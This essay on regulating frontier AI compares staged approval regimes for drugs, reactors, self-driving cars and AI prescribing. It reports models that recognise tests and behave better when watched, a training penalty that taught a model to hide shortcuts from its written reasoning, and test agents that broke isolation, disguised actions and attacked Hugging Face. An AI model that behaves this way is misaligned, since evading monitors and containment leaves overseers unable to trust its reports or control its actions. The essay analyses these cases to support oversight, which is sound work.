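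Auditors have learned some things from interpretability that behaviour alone did not reveal. When Claude Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, Anthropic found internal signs that the model represented those actions as wrong while carrying them out. This makes it less likely that the cause was a simple misunderstanding, which developers would fix differently.

Auditors have also found that models can recognise tests without mentioning it. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding exercises where a model could easily cheat the grader, about 24% of Claude Fable 5's training episodes contained hidden signs that it knew it was being graded. In about 6% of episodes, the model exploited this knowledge. This affected how it presented its work but not the code itself, and its written reasoning almost never mentioned being graded.

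Researchers can go further and intervene in a model's internal workings. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for the internal pattern that goes with recognising a test, suppressed it, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. This is the most useful kind of interpretability evidence for a regulator, since it directly addresses whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test. A behavioural test leaves that question open. The experiment isn't conclusive, because the researchers may suppress only part of the pattern or disturb something else along with it.

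Companies' reports on this work can be hard to use. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped something it did. Some 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need that information to decide how far to discount the good results.

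In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The reason it gave was recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, a problem people learned about because something had gone wrong rather than through interpretability.

### Why it can't yet rule out deception

In a 2025 essay, Amodei hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, might let developers block every "jailbreak" (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model holds. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, used to believe that it offered a route to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind.

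Nanda mainly argues that critics hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the tools that separate them make errors. An auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule it out. Current explanations fall far short of either figure. One commenter on Nanda's post estimated that the best ones account for roughly 20 to 50% of the small part of a model that researchers were trying to explain.

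Another reader mentioned a deception detector reported to be 95 to 99% accurate. Even at 99%, most of its alarms would be false if deception were rare. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive and the detector is right 99% of the time about both honest and deceptive answers. In a million answers, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Nanda also said he would be shocked if such detectors exceeded 99% accuracy on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

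In a later interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of interpretability, deep and reliable knowledge of what AI systems are thinking, was probably dead. He allowed that large numbers of AI systems doing research might make breakthroughs that people can't foresee. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so this exception deserves more weight now. But the audits of late 2026 still report signs, correlations and a few experiments, not a full account of any frontier model.

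Nanda would keep interpretability as one of several imperfect checks, though he would probably start with a simpler one, reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. A flawed check is still worth having if it fails for different reasons from the others. If behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and an internal audit misses half of the ones they miss, the two together miss one in twenty, which is a clear improvement but still far from one in a billion.

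### Which requirement a developer could meet today

Any developer could meet a weak understanding requirement now. The developer would have to list the questions its behavioural tests leave unsettled, report what its interpretability researchers looked for and failed to find, and say how accurate their tools are. Anthropic already publishes some of this. The dispute over the Mythos 5.2 figures is a reason to make these disclosures compulsory, because a company that chooses what to disclose can leave out the most important number.

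Developers with good interpretability teams could also meet a narrow version of the strong requirement. The hypothetical model that refuses all of 10,000 requests for help with a pathogen might do so because it recognizes that it is being tested. A regulator could require the developer to write down what it expects the model to do without that recognition, then suppress the recognition and run the same requests again. If the model then helped with 500 of them, the original result would have been badly misleading. If it still refused them all, the regulator would have less reason to doubt the refusals, though the developer would still not have explained what causes them.

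Nobody can fully meet the strong requirement for a frontier model, so demanding it today would amount to a ban. Even a developer that had found the computation behind the model's refusals couldn't rule out deception without knowing that nothing else in the network could override that computation.

Testing alone is probably good enough for harms that are fairly common, that people notice, and that affect a few users at a time. It isn't good enough for a disaster that must almost never happen, and interpretability can't yet provide the missing assurance. Following the example of the British nuclear limit, a regulator could refuse to accept any claim that a model's refusals fail less often than, say, once in 10,000 dangerous requests, however many tests the developer had run. If that wasn't safe enough, the developer would also have to rely on another safeguard, such as a separate system that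 screens requests, checks on who may use the model, or controls on the materials needed to make a pathogen.

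## Does behaviour in a limited trial predict behaviour in mass use?

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a product's failure rate only under the conditions of the trial. To apply the result to everyone else, a regulator must assume that later users will resemble the first ones and that the product will behave the same way with them. Drug trials, prototype flights and test reactors depend on this assumption, and it has failed badly for products much simpler than an AI model.

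### Rofecoxib and Volkswagen

Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx), an arthritis painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older ones, in 1999. Before approval, Merck had mostly tested it for short periods on people with a low risk of heart disease. In a trial of about 8,000 patients that ended in 2000, those on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. But in 2004 a three-year trial found that people on rofecoxib had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as people on a placebo, with the difference appearing after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug, which some 80 million people had taken.

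Early trials can miss such a danger. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack, and a company gives it to 1,500 fairly healthy people for six months and a placebo to another 1,500. If such people normally have 2 heart attacks per 1,000 a year, the company should expect about 3 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Doctors then prescribe the drug to a million older patients, who normally have 20 heart attacks per 1,000 a year. The drug acts on the body in the same way and doubles their risk too, causing 20,000 extra heart attacks a year.

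Volkswagen's diesel cars were programmed to behave differently in emissions tests than on the road. Until 2015, the company sold cars with software that recognised a laboratory test from the steering, speed, air pressure and engine running time. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

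Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. More laboratory tests would only have produced more good results. In 2017, a group of computer scientists analysed the engine software and found the cause, a check for test conditions that included stored curves of the distance a car covers during official tests.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the conditions that its software used to detect an emissions test, so investigators could read them in the code. A neural network might learn during training to behave differently when tested, without anybody intending it, and AI auditors would have no line of code to find.

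### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Joe Needham and colleagues with the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness, in 2025. Needham's group collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models to identify which were tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

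Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, because a question that reveals one model's awareness can leave another close to guessing. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

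One study also found a flaw in how researchers had been measuring whether conversations look like tests. Every model used as a judge rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, so a model's score depends partly on which model wrote the transcripts. This complicates a promising remedy, in which testers take a real conversation, delete the last answer and have the new model write its own. The bias remained even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages.

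All these scores come from asking a model directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Evidence about unprompted recognition comes mainly from what models write while they work. In tests for scheming, Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of test runs in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

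It is harmless for a model to recognise a trial if it behaves the same way anyway. Until recently there was some reason to hope that it would. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it. peralice calls this result very tentative, and it covers only one environment. But a regulator who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the 34% rate almost fivefold.

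The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much it changes as a result. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of the tasks it takes for tests and 30% of those it takes for real work. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

If it mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, customers will experience

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.1%

Running ten times as many tests would measure the 3.9% more precisely and bring nobody closer to the 27.1%.

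A regulator can't correct for this by discounting every good result, because the change can go in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences. It may also deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities.

Developers can try to keep models from recognising tests, or train them to behave the same way regardless. Anthropic mainly does the second. cheema quotes the company's published principles for Claude, under which a model may notice a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. Training for consistent behaviour seems the better long-term aim, since each generation of models gets better at recognising tests. Anthropic hasn't fully achieved it. When its researchers suppressed internal signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.7, the model became somewhat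 more deceptive, though the company called the effect modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### How a penalty can hide misbehaviour

Testers can also read a model's written reasoning, the check Neel Nanda would probably start with. In October 2026 Google gave an example of how training can make this check less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

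Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main ones in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

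Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there would have been 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

This was one small run, separate from any model Google sells, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere, but the cause is general. Penalising a model for what it writes can teach it either to stop doing the thing or to stop writing about it, and the score looks the same either way. A regulator who wants to rely on written reasoning therefore needs the training records to see whether the developer has trained the model against that check. The regulator may also need tests that don't exist yet. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, which nobody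 knew when Google released it because the benchmark for this didn't exist yet.

### Harms that appear only at scale

Even if a trial involves the right people and the product behaves as it normally would, it can miss dangers that appear only when many units are in use at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. A trial with five cars would have missed this problem because the staff could have answered every request promptly.

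Copies of a program can also affect one another. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that began letting software set their prices. In places with only two stations, profit margins rose only when both adopted the software, probably because the programs learned not to undercut each other. A trial at one station in each place would have missed this effect.

AI models could produce more of these effects than petrol pricing software, because one model may negotiate, trade, write code and check other models' work for millions of customers. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy misreads a medical scan, a second is likely to misread it too, whereas a second doctor catches many of the first doctor's errors.

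Users also change as they use a system. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics followed doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed. But a short trial comparing doctors with and without AI would have measured the benefit and missed any loss of skill, which takes time.

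Early releases often leave out attackers, who adapt faster than doctors do. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity than the public version, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. This is a sensible precaution, but as a trial it has the same weakness as the early rofecoxib studies, because it leaves out the highest-risk people, in this case those most likely to cause harm.

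### California's driverless cars

Several places already run staged trials of AI, and California's are the most developed. A company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test a self-driving car with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars commercially. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission.

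Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed every stage by August 2023, when the commission let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

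On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. It left the permit for testing with a driver in place, so Cruise was back at the first stage. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

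When Cruise recalled the software, it estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a test of reasonable length would probably not have included one. The rules California adopted in April 2026 require companies to drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). At that estimated rate, a 50,000-mile test would have had at most a 0.5% chance of revealing the fault that ended Cruise's service.

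The mileage minimum can therefore reveal only faults that show up often. California relies on other measures for the rest. Companies must submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. They must report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, along with the miles driven, so the DMV can calculate rates. Police can send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather instead of suspending its service altogether.

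The safety record since Cruise has been good, at least for the largest operator. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, mostly in California and Arizona. By the company's own analysis, they had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death. By the rule of three, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

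Nearly all of this evidence came from commercial service. The permits issued before that service began could only make it reasonably likely that collecting the evidence wouldn't hurt many people. Even after 100 million miles, Waymo had to recall its software in December 2025 because its cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia.

### Utah's prescriptions

Utah is trying something similar in medicine. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the state began a pilot in October 2026 in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions after the fact for the next 400, and check a weekly sample after that.

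If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100, then by the rule of three their rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 with none, the limit falls to 0.6%. These limits offer only modest assurance, but the mistakes mostly cause rashes and waste money, and the physician can stop those in the first group before they reach a patient.

An older pilot in the state covers more dangerous drugs. It uses software from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* lists 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines. Accounts of the checks differ. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients as they come and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will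 See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%.

If 250 reviews have to cover all 191 drugs, each drug gets little more than one on average, and physicians could easily miss a mistake that affects only one drug. With 250 reviews per class, they would have a fair chance of catching it. Either way, they are checking whether they agree with the software's decisions, and they would have to follow the patients to learn whether those decisions were correct.

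Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the Doctronic pilot a flawed regulatory playbook and urges caution, although renewing a stable prescription may look like a small step. Utah has since gone further by letting software start a treatment, though for a much milder condition.

### Why a frontier model is harder to try out

The trials in California and Utah are informative because each system does one job. Later acne patients are much like earlier ones, and a taxi that stays on the same streets encounters mostly the same situations in its second year as in its first. People can also recognise the harms, count them per mile or per prescription, and compare the rates with those of human drivers or doctors. When Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian, the victim, the emergency services and the public all knew that something had gone wrong, even if the company was slow to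 explain it.

Some uses of a frontier model share these features. A company that has a model answer questions about lost parcels could run a trial much like Utah's, with staff approving the first few hundred answers, and learn a good deal from it. But it would learn little about how the same model would behave as an agent with access to the company's servers, or with a customer who wanted help making a pathogen. Someone who received such help would not report it as a fault, and nobody has a useful human baseline for it.

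Regulators also have little reason to suspect that the cars and the prescribing software behave differently under observation, but developers' own measurements now give them reason to suspect this of frontier models.

### What internal evidence would have to show

The hypothetical model refuses all of 10,000 requests for help with a pathogen. To treat those refusals as a fair sample of its behaviour in use, a regulator would need to know that they didn't depend on anything peculiar to the test. Repeating the requests while suppressing the model's recognition of the test is convincing only if the suppression works. The developer could check that by training a copy of the model to refuse only when it detects a test, then seeing whether the method exposes the copy. If it doesn't, the method's results on the original model are no evidence that the original is sound.

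Even a model that doesn't recognise the test might refuse only because the testers wrote in English, asked directly or gave up after one attempt. The developer would therefore have to identify what produces the refusals and show that the same process produces them after a small release, when ordinary users and people trying to break the safeguards send similar requests. If refusals in use came from a different part of the network, the 10,000 results would no longer apply to them. Interpretability researchers can run only parts of this comparison today.

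Success would make the test roughly as reliable as an ordinary drug trial again. The 10,000 refusals would then support an upper limit of 3 failures per 10,000 dangerous requests, but only for requests like those in the sample.

Internal evidence would help much less with harms that come from the scale of use. An auditor who understood every computation in a Waymo car would still have needed to know how many people were on duty to answer the car's requests during a power cut. A regulator can look for such problems only by letting use grow in steps small enough to reverse and having someone count harms across all users at each step. California can now do this by capping the size of a company's fleet. An AI regulator could cap the number of users, or the number of copies that may work together, and raise the cap as results came in.

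## Does the danger begin before the first approval?

California and Utah could wait for companies to apply because neither a driverless taxi in a garage nor prescribing software without patients endangers anyone. The older regimes for drugs, nuclear plants and aircraft likewise require permission before people first face serious danger, and leave companies fairly free until then.

| Regime | What a company may do without permission | First gate | First serious exposure |
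|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Make a molecule and test it on cells and animals | Before the first human dose | The first volunteers |
| Nuclear plants | Design the plant and test parts without fuel | Before safety-related construction, with another gate before loading fuel | The fuelled reactor |
| Aircraft | Design and build a prototype and test it on the ground | Before the first flight | The test crew |

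Nuclear regulators get involved years before fuel arrives on the site, because mistakes in poured concrete are expensive to correct and, as the Shoreham plant showed, it is hard to refuse a license to a finished plant.

### The first dose of TGN1412

An early approval step can still fail if everyone misunderstands the product. Britain began regulating phase 1 trials only in May 2004, according to *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*. Less than two years later, its regulator approved a trial that nearly killed six people.

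The drug was TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It attaches to CD28, a receptor on white blood cells called T cells, and makes them multiply. The company expected this to produce mainly regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. TeGenero tested the drug on two species of monkey because their CD28 appeared to match the human version (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). The monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. The first human dose was 500 times smaller, and British and German regulators allowed the trial.

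On 13 March 2006, doctors at a private unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave the drug to six healthy men. Their T cells released a flood of inflammatory signals, and their organs began to fail. All six were in intensive care within 16 hours. They survived, but some have permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*.

Investigators found nothing wrong with how TeGenero had made the drug. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of the CD28 receptor in 25 monkeys was identical to the human form, although some scientists suspected a slight difference. The drug attached to the monkeys' cells just as well, but didn't set off the same reaction inside them. Researchers proposed a probable explanation only in 2010, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric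 B Cell Leukemia*. In humans, the drug also activates effector memory T cells, which release inflammatory signals, but the same cells in those monkeys don't carry CD28.

TeGenero was right about the receptor but didn't know which cells had it. Its theory also made a dose 500 times smaller look very cautious, but later calculations suggested this dose was enough to occupy about 90% of the volunteers' CD28 receptors.

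Giving one man the drug and waiting long enough for a reaction before dosing the others would have spared most of them, even with the wrong theory. Instead, the doctors gave it to all six within a short time, and Attarwala notes that the first was already ill when the last received it. An expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended this precaution for similar trials (Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* covers its interim report). The group also wanted regulators to have access to independent experts.

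The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first human trials in 2007. For high-risk drugs, it told companies to start from the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, instead of relying only on the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals. The agency revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* describes the revision, which covers giving the drug to one person before the rest of a group, waiting between participants and limiting the maximum exposure. Most of these changes reduce the harm to participants if researchers are wrong about how the drug acts in people.

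### Why a gate at public release comes late

A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, months before the developer releases it. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The main purpose was to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Many were probably minor, and the company said no incident had prompted the delay. But a regulator who waited for a release application would have had no reason to ask about any of these issues.

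Developers also use new models to build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. A flaw in one model can therefore affect its successor before a regulator has seen either. For instance, a model that cheats when it detects no monitoring might write the tests for the next one. If approval were required only for public release, companies would also have a reason to keep their strongest models for internal use.

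A model can do harm during testing too. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents, mostly those with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

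The agents seem to have been trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their task and carried on. Agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records METR evaluated. Investigators found only a handful that had considered alerting OpenAI and none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

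This account is incomplete. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. They didn't cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The volume of material also forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

At least one of the models was internal to OpenAI, so a rule about public release would not have covered that model's part in the attack. More importantly, every proposal for approving AI depends on tests like this one, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside a test environment. A law that required more testing without securing the tests could therefore increase the danger.

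Drug regulators require permission for the first human trial because it exposes people to the drug, and an AI regulator could require permission for large tests of agents. A developer would have to show that the agents couldn't reach outside systems, then start with a few and add more in steps. The interval between steps would matter, because the agents' main message board started on the evening of 8 July and the attack didn't begin until 11 July. A developer that watched a small group for an afternoon would probably have seen nothing alarming.

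### Amodei's two essays

In June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases. By November he wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. One was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. The other was how fast AI had begun to improve with AI's help.

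In September, Amodei asked every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access.

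The November essay gives an early outline of a law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally. The law would also bar companies from using a much more capable model to improve the abilities of future models during a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, though safety and security staff can still use the new model during those days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the commitment is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can control, the waits would delay that model by at most 84 days (6 × 14).

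Staff can keep using the previous model during a wait, so research continues. Suppose the new model would let them work 10% faster. In 60 days with the old model, they do what would have taken about 54.5 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait sets research back only about 5.5 days. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait sets research back 30 days. The delay is therefore greatest when a model is much better than the last, which is also when caution is most useful.

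These delays add up over several models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months and 14-day waits by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects waits of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

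### Approval or only a delay

A waiting period becomes an approval stage if somebody can refuse permission at the end of it. The FDA's 30-day review before a first human trial works this way. Amodei's outline contains both a wait and a government power to block internal use, so a law could combine the two. Anthropic's 14-day wait is only a delay, because no outsider can extend it if something looks wrong.

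The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposed framework for testing by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI. CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes stricter rules, which would require a developer to make a positive case for safety before each new stage of development.

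A regulator with that power would have to know what it wanted to learn. Before a model helps to build its successor, a developer could reasonably try to answer these questions:

- *Would the company notice sabotage?* Staff could plant 300 attempts in ordinary research work. If the monitors caught all of them, the rule of three would put the rate of misses below 1%, though only for attempts like those.
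- *Does the model cheat on research tasks it can't do honestly?* The July incident suggests including some impossible tasks on purpose, in a secure environment.
- *Do the good results depend on the model knowing that it is being tested?* Researchers could suppress its recognition of tests and repeat them.
- *Do many copies behave like one?* This needs larger trials, with the precautions that the July test lacked.

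A well-prepared team could do much of this in 60 days and some of it in 14, but would miss problems that take longer to appear. For example, Attarwala describes a pilot study in which 43 patients took fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, for two or four weeks and at first showed no sign of liver damage. In a later trial, a patient's liver began to fail in the 13th week. Doctors stopped the trial, but five participants died. AI testers can run many copies at once and simulate months of work quickly, but they can't be sure that a simulation will reproduce what happens when agents keep memories and work together for months.

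Lifland supports a legal wait and would make it longer, but is sceptical of deciding the pace of AI by judging each company's case for safety. He thinks risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about whether a model is safe enough, and prefers limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research. A fixed 60-day wait also avoids those disputes, because it only requires counting days, but a developer that has learned nothing may still proceed on day 61. Lawmakers could set a minimum wait and let the regulator extend it if the developer failed a test agreed in advance. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) goes further and proposes that other developers pause related work too.

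### Harmless research and hidden models

Requiring approval early could delay research that endangers nobody. A rule about all training would cover students' projects and models that sort photographs. It is also hard to say which work improves a model's abilities. Amodei points out that AI companies have long used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. The exemption for safety research could become a loophole, because a better way of finding a model's mistakes may also help make it more capable.

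annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, tries to keep the burden small. The wait would apply only above a minimum level of ability, and only to models substantially more capable than the last one to finish a wait. A developer could go on training the same model in the meantime. annawang would allow this partly because a ban would give developers a reason to save fewer intermediate versions for testing. An auditor could also permit early use in an emergency, for example to stop a harmful model that was already causing damage.

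Even a narrow rule would slow down companies that are racing each other. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legally required wait would delay all of them, which makes it easier to accept than a voluntary one, but it wouldn't bind their foreign competitors.

Enforcement is harder than with a reactor or a clinical trial, because nobody outside a company can see which model its staff are using. Under annawang's scheme, the developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, and the wait would start on that date. The auditor could then check that a model in use was one the developer had filed, but couldn't use the hash to find a model the company never filed. That would require access to the company's computers and staff, which is the main argument for embedded evaluators.

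The first results of such access are encouraging but limited. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

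The evaluators also depend on companies to invite them back. METR admits that while writing about the Hugging Face incident, it was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would remove most of that pressure, and a regulator could read the evidence that companies want to keep from competitors.

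### What a developer could explain before training

Before there is a model to inspect, a regulator can ask the developer what it understands about the previous model and the training method, and why it expects the next model to resemble the last. The training permits modelled on nuclear licensing would call for a list of open questions, and *Certified Safe* calls for forecasts of a model's abilities. A developer could also forecast misbehaviour.

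Suppose a developer believes that impossible tasks in training teach models to cheat. It could train two small models identically, except that only the first had such tasks, and predict beforehand how much less the second would cheat. Google did a similar experiment when it compared training runs with and without a penalty on written reasoning, though it did so after an accident. If the prediction held, the developer would remove impossible tasks from the large run and state the range of cheating it expected at the first few checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training). A result well outside that range would mean the developer had misunderstood something, and it would stop training until it found out what.

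TGN1412 is a warning about extrapolating from the small models to the large one. Interpretability researchers might find the same internal pattern in both, much as TeGenero found the same receptor in monkeys and humans, even if the pattern has different effects in the larger model. So the developer should state before training which similarities it is relying on, and test their effects in the new model as soon as a checkpoint is capable enough to show the behaviour.

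If a behaviour first appears in a new model, researchers cannot explain it by studying earlier ones. To guard against such behaviour, a regulator would have to require the developer to secure its computers before training starts, and to run only a few copies of each new checkpoint, cut off from the outside world, before running thousands.

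## Does approval still hold after the system changes?

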